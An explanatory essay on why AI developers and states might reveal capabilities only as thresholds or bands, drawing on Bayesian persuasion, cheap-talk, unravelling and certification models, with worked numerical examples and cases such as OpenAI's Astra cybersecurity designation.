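# Revealing AI capabilities only as thresholds or bands

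## What coarse disclosure is and what it is for

Coarse disclosure means reporting a result only as a threshold crossed, or as one of a few broad bands, when finer results exist. For example, in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal. Outsiders can't tell from the label alone whether Astra barely met the threshold or far exceeded it. OpenAI also gave some test scores, including a perfect score on a benchmark for building exploits from known flaws, and promised more detail at launch.

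A competing company or foreign government that reads that announcement and believes it learns roughly how strong Astra is. It also learns that somebody has built a model with these abilities, which it may have doubted. It can even start to estimate how fast OpenAI is moving, because OpenAI had deployed the first model it treated as "High", the level below Critical, only in February. OpenAI may have wanted competitors to know only some of this.

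### Thresholds, bands and pooling

The *developer* is the company or state that holds the capability and decides what to reveal. The *rival* is the competing company or state that hears the disclosure and decides how to respond. A *threshold* is a stated level of capability, and the developer reports only whether its capability is above or below that level. A *band* is one of a few ranges of capability, much as a letter grade covers a range of test scores.

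Coarse reports are common outside AI. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, describe certifiers that measure quality finely but publish only "Pass" when they could publish "73 out of 100". One of their examples is the American Energy Star label. A third party measures an appliance's energy use and certifies that it is below a limit, but the label does not show the figure. A refrigerator that barely qualifies therefore has the same label as the most efficient one on the market. Economists call this *pooling*, which means giving different levels the same report so that readers cannot tell them apart. The mandatory EnergyGuide label on large appliances shows the actual energy use and its expected cost. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels from rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five of the mandatory labels they found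 were fine-grained.

### Why a developer might want to be believed

Outsiders find it hard to judge who is ahead in AI. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, so two sides can look at the same facts and disagree about the balance of power. Some proposals would deter AI breakthroughs by threatening sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state which overestimates its rival might then attack a harmless project, while one which underestimates its rival might miss a breakthrough.

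Deterrence is the most familiar reason to correct a rival's estimate, since a weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American defence strategy, Mahnken (2020) points out that competitors who discount real but classified capabilities may become too confident of winning a war, and perhaps start one.

A related reason for disclosure is that it could help rival states bargain instead of fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses a standard argument about why rational states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so they would do better to divide whatever is in dispute roughly in proportion to their strength. They can miss that deal when each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a motive to misstate it. A believable report of capability would reduce this problem.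 It would do less about the cause of war that the essay gives more weight, which is that neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain once the balance of strength has shifted.

The audience may also be people who can prevent harm. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a programme to help defenders patch their systems. Such a warning is of little use if defenders think it is advertising, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

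Regulators need a different kind of assurance, that the developer has noticed a danger and is handling it. When OpenAI first said, on August 7, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it listed the security controls it was tightening and said it would work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency with the public and the safety and security communities as its reason for the disclosure.

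Foreign governments may need reassurance too, so a developer might gain from leaving its exact lead vague. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Adversaries who perceive a severe enough threat might take extreme preventive action. Patell and Guest find reassurance hardest when everyone is certain that only the United States will obtain the new capabilities, and easier when adversaries have realistic doubts about that. Publishing full proof of an overwhelming lead would remove those doubts.

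### Why it might not want to show the results

Detailed results can themselves be dangerous. Some of the evidence behind the Astra designation consisted of working attacks on a browser and an operating system, including some that used flaws nobody had yet fixed. An inspector checking the results might also see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, and training and user data, all of which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists as highly sensitive.

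The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman trace many failures of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security, an argument that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies to AI. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. States face a version of this trade-off even without a treaty, because they gain political advantage by signalling a secret capability but protect its usefulness in war by hiding it. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more willing to signal when the adversary may be unable to respond with countermeasures.

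In AI, a rival's countermeasure to a disclosure is often *pursuit*, which means speeding up its own work, for example by bringing forward a training run. In Ding's model, pursuit hurts a laboratory more when its lead is valuable, so more advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often.

Reporting a capability less precisely can keep some of the benefits of disclosure while reducing the drawbacks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a brief on signalling about AI that policymakers choose whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. For American deterrence policy, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a detailed and largely classified plan for responding to attacks on American AI systems, paired with a public version that is "concise and deliberately less specific". That proposal concerns planned responses rather than capabilities, but the same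 reasoning applies to both.

### Level, feasibility and pace

*Leakage* is what the rival learns from a disclosure beyond what the developer wanted to reveal. Three facts can leak, and hiding one does not hide the others.

The most obvious information a report can reveal is the capability level reached. Any believed report narrows the range of levels a rival considers possible, and a narrow band, or a threshold near the top of the scale, narrows it a great deal. Wider bands reveal less.

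Feasibility is the fact that something can be done at all. A rival that knows a problem has a solution, or that a method works, can commit resources it would otherwise have held back. OpenAI describes an example in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, 2026, the day of the Astra announcement, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. OpenAI says the model had settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, about 88 hours later.

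The rumour contained no method and no score, and it was partly wrong. The two outside mathematicians behind it had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which OpenAI discovered only after finishing its own proof. OpenAI says it also started because its own model had suddenly improved, so the rumour was not the only cause. Still, very coarse and inaccurate news helped start a large effort within a day, and making it vaguer would have done little to prevent that.

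Coarse reports can still reveal a developer's pace, meaning how quickly it is improving, because a rival can compare their dates. OpenAI deployed its first "High" model in February, reported on August 7 that it could not rule out "Critical", and confirmed "Critical" on September 1. A developer that wants to hide its pace has to control when it reports, which may be difficult if the same news is an urgent warning to defenders.

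### An example on a scale from 0 to 100

To compare the developer's choices, suppose that capability lies between 0 and 100. The developer knows the true level, while the rival starts out thinking that every level is equally likely. The rival must either hold firm or concede, which might mean accepting the developer's terms or dropping out of a contest. It concedes only if the level it expects, averaged over the possibilities, is at least 60. A rival that thinks 30 and 100 are equally likely expects 65 and concedes, even though the true level may be 30.

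The rival's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before the disclosure, and its *posterior* is the set it assigns afterwards. On its prior alone, the rival in the example holds firm, so the developer has to raise the rival's expectation to 60 and wants to reveal as little else as possible.

Real capabilities do not fit neatly on a single scale. OpenAI's Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, so two models could meet it for different reasons. A rival also does not always concede when it learns that it is behind. In Ding's model, news of the developer's progress encourages the rival to keep going because it can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage it. A developer that hopes for a concession is therefore assuming that the rival sees the lead as too large to close.

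### From silence to full results

The developer has four options. The table shows them for a true level of 73 and, purely as an illustration, a threshold of 50.

| Option | What the rival hears | What the rival has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | There is no claim to trust, and perhaps no result |
| Bare claim | "Above 50", from the developer | The developer's honesty |
| Verified coarse report | "Above 50", with proof or a certifier's word | The proof, or the certifier's skill and independence |
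| Full results | 73, with the tests behind it | That the tests measure what matters |

A developer that stays silent can still give away information about its result. Suppose the rival knows that the developer has a result and could prove it at no cost. A developer at 100 would then disclose its result to avoid being taken for an average one. The best of those still silent would have the same reason to disclose, and so on down the scale, until only the weakest had nothing to gain. In this process, called *unravelling*, listeners treat silence as bad news until everyone with evidence discloses. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics, lists the strong assumptions behind unravelling, including that disclosure costs nothing and that quality has a single, well-defined dimension.

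Those assumptions often don't hold for AI developers, because a rival may not know that a strong model exists. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after the delay that precedes deployment. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds.

A bare claim is hard to trust because it takes little effort to make, whether or not it is true. Mahnken suggests that the United States might hint at capabilities "that may not yet exist" in order to strengthen deterrence, and rivals can read that advice too. A state that fears sabotage has the opposite motive, to understate its progress. *Credibility* is how far a disclosure moves the beliefs of a listener who knows the developer's motives, so even a true statement can have no credibility.

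Verification is meant to make a capability claim credible. A *certifier* is a third party that measures the capability and publishes a report about it. Certifiers have their own interests. Dranove and Jin discuss bond-rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers whose bonds they rate and may grade generously to win more business. The Astra designation falls between a bare claim and a verified report, because OpenAI published its criteria and some evidence but made the judgement itself.

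It also matters when the developer chose the threshold. *Commitment* means being bound to a reporting rule before the result is known. Without commitment, a developer can look at its score and then set the threshold just below it. A rival that suspects this will take "above 70" to mean 71. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, well before its models approached such levels, which limits this kind of choice but doesn't rule it out.

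Publishing full results leaves a rival the least room for doubt, but it also gives the rival the most information to use. Customers may eventually discover the results anyway by testing a released model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on September 3, two days after the designation, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

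### Where the evidence comes from

There is little research on these choices in AI, and it is recent. Ding's November 2026 paper deals directly with what a rival infers from a safety warning, and few formal models of AI races came before it. Most of the theory comes from economics, including work on Bayesian persuasion, the study of which information to reveal to rational listeners. Kamenica's *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (2019) gives the example of a school that may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades. Most of the data comes from industries such as finance and consumer goods.

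This evidence is more relevant to belief than to leakage. It is relevant to belief because a bond buyer and a rival laboratory both have to ask why this source is giving them this grade. It is less relevant to leakage because someone reading an Energy Star label is shopping for a refrigerator rather than competing with its maker. Accounting research, which Ding builds on, has studied firms whose announcements reach investors and a competitor at once, but that competitor is deciding whether to enter or invest in a market and does not share an accident risk with the firm.

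## Persuasion models: when revealing less achieves more

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model. A sender commits to a rule for gathering and reporting information. The receiver knows the rule and the sender's motives, hears the report and acts. The sender can't falsify or hide the result once it is in. In the 0-to-100 example, the developer is the sender, the rival is the receiver, and the developer wants the rival to concede as often as possible.

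### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both start out believing the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, but must by law report everything the investigation finds.

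Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect one. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the best investigation for the prosecutor returns "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge convicts when she hears "guilty", because she knows the chance of real guilt is exactly half, and acquits when she hears "innocent", because she is then certain of it. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

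The judge makes no mistake here, because convicting is as good as acquitting when the odds are even. The prosecutor is limited because any investigation sorts the 100 defendants into piles without changing how many are guilty. If half of one pile is guilty, some other pile must be less than 30% guilty to make up for it. The judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each report occurs, therefore average to her prior: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on the sender, since every set of posteriors that averages to the prior has a reporting rule that produces it.

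That result turns the choice of a rule into a choice of posteriors:

V(μ₀) = max Σ τᵢ v(μᵢ), subject to Σ τᵢ μᵢ = μ₀

Here μ₀ is the prior, μᵢ is the posterior after report i, τᵢ is the probability of that report, and v(μ) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver's belief is μ. The solution can be found by plotting v against the belief and stretching a string tightly over the top of the graph. The string traces the *concave envelope* of v, and its height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve. The sender's best posteriors are those where the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between beliefs 0 and 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

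The prosecutor gains because the judge would acquit at a 0.3 probability of guilt, and would still acquit at 0.2 or 0. Making some defendants look more innocent therefore doesn't lose the prosecutor any convictions, and it allows others to look guilty enough to convict.

### The 0-to-100 example solved

The rival in the example concedes only if it expects a level of at least 60, and before any report it expects 50. *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) solves this case for any required level. Suppose the developer reports only whether its level is at least some pass mark c. All levels are equally likely, so the average level among those that pass is (c + 100)/2, which equals 60 when c is 20. With a pass mark of 20, the rival therefore concedes 80% of the time. Under full disclosure, it concedes only when the level itself is at least 60, which happens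 40% of the time. For any required level between 50 and 100, the rival concedes twice as often under the best pass mark as under full disclosure.

The table compares several rules. Its last column assumes that conceding to a developer at level x is worth x − 60 points more to the rival than holding firm.

| Reporting rule | Rival's expectation after the best report | Chance of concession | Rival's average gain |
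|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Full results | The exact level | 40% | 8 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 80 | 40% | 8 |
| Pass mark of 50 | 75 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Pass mark of 20 | 60 | 80% | 0 |
| Pass mark of 10 | 55 | 0% | 0 |

Levels above 60 exceed the rival's bar by enough that pooling them with levels between 20 and 60 lets the whole group clear it. Disclosing "above 20" also reveals less than disclosing "above 60", because it rules out only the bottom fifth of the scale instead of the bottom three fifths.

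Coarseness alone doesn't hurt the rival. A pass mark of 60 is as useful to it as the full results, because it only needs to know whether the developer is above or below 60. With a pass mark of 20, the rival does no better on average than if it had heard nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in a product-trial example, where the seller's best trial leaves the remaining customers just willing to buy and the seller captures all of their surplus.

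The best pass mark leaves little room for error. At a mark of 19, the average of those that pass is 59.5, which is too low for the rival ever to concede. A developer with any doubt about the bar would therefore set a higher mark.

If a string is stretched over this example, with the rival's expected level on the horizontal axis, its height at 50 is about 83%, slightly more than the 80% that the pass mark achieves. To reach 83%, every developer below the pass mark would have to be at exactly 0, but their levels run from 0 to 20 and average 10. For this reason, Kamenica and Gentzkow treat an envelope drawn over expected levels as only an upper limit.

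### When one threshold is best, and when bands are

A threshold works well here partly because capability varies smoothly. If the level were instead either 0 or 100, with equal odds, pooling the two would give an expectation of only 50, so the best threshold would separate them and the developer would win half the time. With a random label, the developer could win 83% of the time by always reporting "pass" at 100 and reporting it with probability two thirds at 0. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that such randomness may be hard to enforce, whereas anyone who later learns the level can check whether the developer applied a simple threshold correctly.

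The best rule also depends on how the developer's payoff changes with the rival's expectation. Where the payoff curve gets steeper (is convex), the developer gains by disclosing two levels separately, because the higher level raises the payoff more than the lower one reduces it. Where the curve flattens out (is concave), the developer gains by pooling the two levels into one band.

A developer usually won't know exactly where the rival's bar is. Its chance of winning a concession at an expected level m is the probability that the bar is no higher than m. If the bar is most likely to be near 60, and less likely the further one moves from 60, that probability follows an S-shaped curve that steepens up to 60 and then flattens. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) prove that the best rule for an S-shaped payoff reveals every level below some cutoff exactly and gives all higher levels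 a single label. An AI developer following this rule would publish exact scores for weak models and only "above the threshold" for strong ones. A rule of this form is best whatever the prior, but for any payoff without the S shape, a different rule does better under some prior. If the S is inverted, the best rule pools the low levels and reveals the high ones.

In the 2019 version, Kolotilin and colleagues also find that a sender reveals less, pooling more levels, when the receiver is easier to persuade, or when the sender cares less about the receiver's welfare or is surer of the receiver's preferences.

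Several bands can be best when the rival has more than two responses. Suppose the rival makes a small concession, worth 1 to the developer, if it expects a score of at least 60, and a large one, worth 3, if it expects at least 90. A single pass mark of 20 gives the developer 0.8 on average. Three bands, split at 40 and 80, give 1.0. The top band occurs 20% of the time, averages 90 and brings the large concession. The middle band occurs 40% of the time, averages 60 and brings the small one.

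No other rule gives the developer an average payoff above 1.0, which can be proved with a method from *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019). The paper treats the sender as a consumer who buys beliefs at set prices and pays with the prior. Let the price of a level be zero up to 40, then rise by 0.05 a point until 80 and by 0.1 a point after that. This price is at least as high as the developer's payoff at every expected level. Because the price curve never gets less steep, the price of an average level is at most the average price of the levels pooled in it. The developer's average payoff therefore can't exceed the average price over the whole scale, which is 1.0.

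Hiding the middle is best when the payoff curve steepens, flattens and then steepens again. This could happen if the rival's bar is probably near the middle of the scale but might be close to 100. The weakest and strongest results are then reported exactly, and all results between them share one band. The strongest results are worth revealing because they could win over even a very demanding rival. Dworczak and Martini's conditions guarantee that an ordered rule, in which a stronger level never gets a weaker label, is best for a curve of this shape.

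The opposite curve, which flattens, steepens and flattens again, fits a rival that is probably either easy or very hard to impress. *On Monotone Persuasion* (Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) shows that the best ordered rule for this curve pools the levels at each end of the scale and reveals those in between. As more of the prior's weight moves to the extremes, the revealed middle shrinks until only one threshold is left, and eventually saying nothing can be best. An unordered rule might do better by giving very weak and very strong developers the same label. Kolotilin and colleagues exclude such rules for practical reasons, noting that a bank regulator may be unable to run a credible stress test that scores weaker banks higher.

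### When only a few messages are available

The developer may not get to choose the number of labels. A regulation or industry framework might define three risk levels and require every result to go into one of them. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies a sender that can choose what to investigate and how to assign results to labels but cannot add a label. The limit matters only if there are fewer labels than possible states of the world and also fewer than the receiver's possible responses. A rival that can only concede or hold firm has two responses, so the developer can do as well with a pass-or-fail report as with a richer scale.

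The limit on labels matters more when the rival must choose what kind of concession to make. To adapt one of Aybas and Turkel's numerical examples, suppose a developer's strength lies in cyberattack with probability 0.5, and in biology or automated research with probability 0.25 each. The rival will make a concession suited to one field if it is at least 80% sure the developer's strength lies there, and any of the three concessions counts as success for the developer. With three labels, the developer can name the field and always succeed. With two, its best rule is to use one label for every cyberattack case and just enough of the others that a rival hearing it is exactly 80% sure of cyberattack. This succeeds 62.5% of the time. If the rival needed to be only 70% sure, the developer could always succeed with two labels.

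Aybas and Turkel also prove that, if the sender's worst outcome counts as zero, going from k labels to k + 1 raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value. A third label can therefore at most triple the payoff, a sixth can raise it by at most half, and an eleventh by less than a quarter. Developers that negotiate over a reporting scale have the most at stake in the first few bands.

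An earlier draft of the paper reported that the receiver may prefer coarse communication, but the main text of the 2026 version does not repeat this. In the cyberattack example, having fewer labels does not help the rival. With two labels, the rival either refuses to concede or is exactly indifferent about conceding, so it gains nothing, while with three it learns the field for certain.

### How far the assumptions hold

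Most of these results apply when the rival responds only to the level it expects on average. *Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) notes that the significant progress on disclosure has been in this special case, where utilities are linear in the unknown state. A state that fears domination might instead respond to a small chance that the developer is near 100, even if the average is 40. The results also require that the developer benefit from seeming stronger, which it may not if the rival responds by speeding up its own work.

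The developer also has to know the rival's prior. Suppose the rival believes, without the developer knowing, that nobody can be above 80 yet. This rival expects a developer that passes a mark of 20 to be at 50 on average, so it does not concede. A mark of 40 would persuade either this rival or the original one, but the developer passes it only 60% of the time. Using the higher mark to guard against a mistake about the prior would therefore lose a quarter of the concessions that a mark of 20 wins from the original rival.

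Fuller disclosure can even work better when the two sides have different priors. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* considers two people who disagree about how likely something is and will see the same evidence. Each expects more informative evidence to move the other closer to their own view. If a developer believes a rival underestimates its capabilities, it should therefore expect detailed results to raise the rival's estimate more, on average, than a blurred version would.

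Public announcements also reach more than one listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works if everyone hears the same report, because the sender can add up its payoffs from all the responses. Two rivals with bars at 60 and 90 produce the same kind of stepped payoff as one rival with two possible concessions, so the developer may again want three bands. It might prefer to tell each rival something different privately. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, conclude that private messages are better for the sender unless it wants the listeners to act alike, but an AI developer can rarely count on such messages staying private.

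The most doubtful assumption when applying this model to AI is that the rival can't investigate for itself. A pass mark of 20 leaves the rival exactly indifferent about conceding, so even slight evidence of weakness would stop it from conceding. If the rival's intelligence service can always find out whether the level is above 60, the rival concedes 40% of the time, and the developer gains nothing over full disclosure. If the service succeeds half the time, regardless of the level, the rival concedes 60% of the time.

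The choice of pass mark also affects how much the rival gains from investigating. After a pass at 20, half of the possible levels are below 60, and finding out which side of 60 the developer is on is worth 10 points to the rival on average. After a pass at 50, it is worth only 1 point. If spying takes 2 points off the rival's payoff, the rival will spy after a pass at 20, and the developer will win 40% of the time. With a pass mark of 50, the rival won't spy, and the developer will win 50% of the time. A developer facing a rival with a capable intelligence service should therefore choose a higher pass mark than the basic model recommends, and accept that this reveals more about its level.

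What the rival already knows also matters. Bergemann and Morris find that a sender has less influence over receivers who have information of their own. Such information can also complicate the best disclosure rule. In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya find that when a receiver has private information about quality, the sender does best with nested ranges. A more optimistic receiver accepts across a wider range that contains the range of a less optimistic one. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, shows that payoffs need not consistently rise or fall as the receiver's own information becomes more precise.

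Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the commitment assumption at more length than any other. They list settings where something outside the model makes the sender commit. For example, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that outcomes are the same as under full commitment even if the sender may withhold its result, provided that the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever it does report.

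That defence fits a developer that orders a pass-or-fail test and never sees a finer score. It fits coarse disclosure less well, because the developer usually already has the exact score and could move the pass mark to suit it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more from any other form of communication than from committing in advance to a disclosure rule. In the 0-to-100 example, 80% is therefore the maximum, and a developer that chooses its wording after seeing its score may fall well short of it.

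## Disclosure and certification models: when a coarse claim is believed

In the 0-to-100 example, a developer that commits to reporting only whether its level is above 20 wins a concession 80% of the time. Without that commitment, the developer sees its exact score before deciding what to say. Whether the rival believes a coarse claim then depends on what the developer can prove and, if a certifier does the measuring, on the certifier's interests.

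### Bare claims

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender with private information who sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several bands the information falls in.

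Suppose a government wants cyber defences that match a developer's true level, while the developer wants defences suited to a level 10 points higher. Each is worse off the further the defences are from its own target. The government can't trust exact scores, because a developer at 42 would say 52. It can believe a report with two bands split at 30, preparing for 15 if the report is "below 30" and for 65 if it is "above 30". A developer at exactly 30 wants defences for 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't care which band it reports. Developers below 30 prefer the lower response, because exaggerating would raise it by 50 points, which is more than they want. Developers above 30 prefer the higher response, so both groups report honestly.

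The closer the two sides' interests are, the more bands are possible. If the developer wants to exaggerate by only 2 points, five bands can work, split at 4, 16, 36 and 64. At 25 points or more, no bands work and the government learns nothing. The bands also widen towards the top of the scale, so bare claims distinguish least among the strongest models.

In the concession example, the developer wants the rival to concede whatever the developer's own level is. If some sentence made the rival more likely to concede, developers at every level would say it, including one at 5. The rival would therefore learn nothing from it, still expect a level of 50, and hold firm. The developer can thus use "above 20" to win a concession 80% of the time with commitment, but never without it.

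A developer's warning about cyberattacks may be credible to defenders even without evidence, because their interests are close to the developer's. A rival that overhears the warning can also learn from it if it thinks the developer cares mainly about how the defenders respond.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theories of direct communication assume either cheap talk or verifiable information that the sender can withhold but not misstate. Company announcements usually fall between the two, since a false one can lead to lawsuits or a loss of trust.

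### Verified evidence and unravelling

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold or blur data about a product but can't misstate it. If the salesman says the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

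In the proof, a developer that can publish its exact score won't choose a vaguer report that leads its rival to underestimate it, so the rival's estimate is never too low. A rational rival's estimates are also right on average, so none can be too high, because there are no underestimates to offset it. Every estimate must therefore equal the true level.

Milgrom's buyer purchases a little more for each improvement in expected quality, so every seller gains by looking better. The rival in the concession example has only two responses, so the result follows less directly. Developers above a pass mark of 20 have an average score of exactly 60, and as long as the rival concedes to all of them, a developer at 90 does not need to reveal more. But it loses nothing in the example by publishing its score, and it gains if the rival's bar turns out to be higher than expected.

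If even a few of the strongest developers publish exact scores, the others above 20 average less than 60, and the rival stops conceding to developers that show only a pass. Every developer at 60 or above must then prove its strength to win. Those left between 20 and 60 average 40, so a pass doesn't make the rival concede to them. The developer wins 40% of the time, as it would under full disclosure.

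A pass mark of 60 doesn't have this weakness. No matter how many strong developers publish exact scores, the others that pass still have at least 60, so the rival still concedes. Without commitment, a coarse claim is most secure when its threshold matches the level the rival cares about. A lower mark could still work if no developer had an exact score to publish, for example because a cryptographic or hardware check returned only pass or fail.

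Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, shows that coarse proof can also make cheap talk useful. In one example, a firm is hiring for finance or accounting. Half of the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants, and all of them prefer the finance job. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one, so it rejects anyone who merely claims a skill. A degree proves skill but not the field, so a degree alone isn't enough either, because the firm would have to guess the field at even odds.

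A skilled applicant who shows the degree and names a field can be hired. Analysts name finance, while accountants name each field half the time. The firm hires everyone with a degree who names accounting, but only half of those who name finance. Since applicants value the finance job twice as much, accountants gain nothing by always naming finance. Similarly, if a developer with a certified pass says which field it is strong in, a rival might partly believe the claim.

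### Why silence persists

Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit Verrecchia (1983) and Dye (1985) with two exceptions to unravelling.

In Verrecchia's case, disclosure is costly. Suppose the developer gains equally from each point the rival adds to its estimate of the developer's capability, and publishing costs the developer the equivalent of 20 points. If every developer below 40 stays silent, the rival takes silence to mean 20 on average. A developer at 40 would gain 20 points by publishing, which just covers the cost, and a weaker developer would lose by publishing. For an AI developer, the main cost may be what a rival learns from the evidence. If that cost rises steeply with capability, the strongest developers may stay silent too, in which case the rival can't treat silence as a sign of weakness.

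In Dye's model, the developer may have no evidence to disclose. Developers with poor results can then hide among those that have none. If a developer on the 0-to-100 scale has a provable result half the time, it publishes any result above about 41 and hides the rest. If it has one 90% of the time, the cutoff falls to about 24. A rule that required every developer to test its models would therefore make silence more revealing, even if it didn't require anyone to publish.

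Milgrom's salesman can't hide data in this way because the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In another version of the model, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reports.

AI developers similarly choose which benchmark results to publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that developers can be selective about what they report in benchmark results and model cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests.

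### What certifiers choose to report

A certifier can make a coarse claim credible, but its choice of grades affects how much the claim is worth. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, shows that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen explain that a certifier that passes all but the very worst sellers can charge almost everyone a large fee, because each seller will pay to avoid being taken for one of the few failures.

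Suppose the certifier passes every developer above 1 on the 0-to-100 scale. The rival then expects 50.5 from a certified developer and 0.5 from an uncertified one, so its estimate of any developer that gets a certificate is 50 points higher than it would be without one. The rival believes the certificate completely but learns almost nothing from it, and in the concession example it still holds firm.

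Noise can have a similar effect. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), a certifier whose reports are very noisy can set a very high fee and still certify nearly every firm.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This could happen if a competitor offered the strongest developers a finer grade. Once they left, the original certificate would be worth less, so the next strongest would have a reason to follow.

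Even a monopoly certifier can end up revealing everything if it sells its tests separately. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) studies a seller who buys tests in secret and discloses only the good results. In the paper's example, a plot of land is worth 1 if it is stable enough to build on and 0 if not, and everyone thinks it is stable with probability 3/4.

If buyers expect no test, the land sells for 3/4. A seller who secretly buys an accurate report gains 1/4 whenever the result is good, or 3/16 on average. If the report costs more than that, the market can settle into an outcome where nobody buys it. The engineer could instead sell two reports, one on sinkholes and one on soil compaction. Each has an even chance of a good result, and either good result proves that the land is stable. Whether buyers expect no reports or one, an extra report is worth 1/8 to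 the seller, so the engineer can charge nearly 1/8 for each and be sure of selling both, earning nearly 1/4 instead of 3/16. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, any series of tests that earns the certifier the most it can guarantee reveals the asset's full value. A developer hoping for a coarse report therefore can't count on a profit-seeking certifier to keep the results coarse.

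Harbaugh and Rasmusen instead consider a certifier whose only goal is to inform the public. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Applying costs the sender c, measured in the same units as the public's estimate of its quality. Applying is voluntary, so the certifier has to consider who will apply under each of three schemes.

With exact grades, a sender of quality x that applies gets an estimate of x. If everyone below x stays out, the average quality of uncertified senders is x/2. Applying is worthwhile only if x − x/2 is at least c, so everyone below 2c stays out. The public's expected squared error is then 2c³/3.

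With pass-fail grades split at 1/2, those who pass average 3/4 and the rest average 1/4. The gap is 1/2, so everyone above the mark applies as long as the cost c is no more than 1/2. The expected squared error is then 1/48, compared with 2c³/3 under exact grades. Pass-fail therefore informs the public better when c is between about 0.315 and 1/2.

The "honors" scheme gives an exact grade above 2c, a plain "pass" between c and 2c, and nothing below c. Its expected squared error is c³/6, a quarter of that with exact grades. The table shows all three as typical errors (the square root of the expected squared error) on the 0-to-100 scale. With no certificates, the typical error would be 29 points.

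| Cost of applying | Exact grades | Pass-fail | Honors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 points | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| 40 points | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 50 points | 29 | 14 | 14 |

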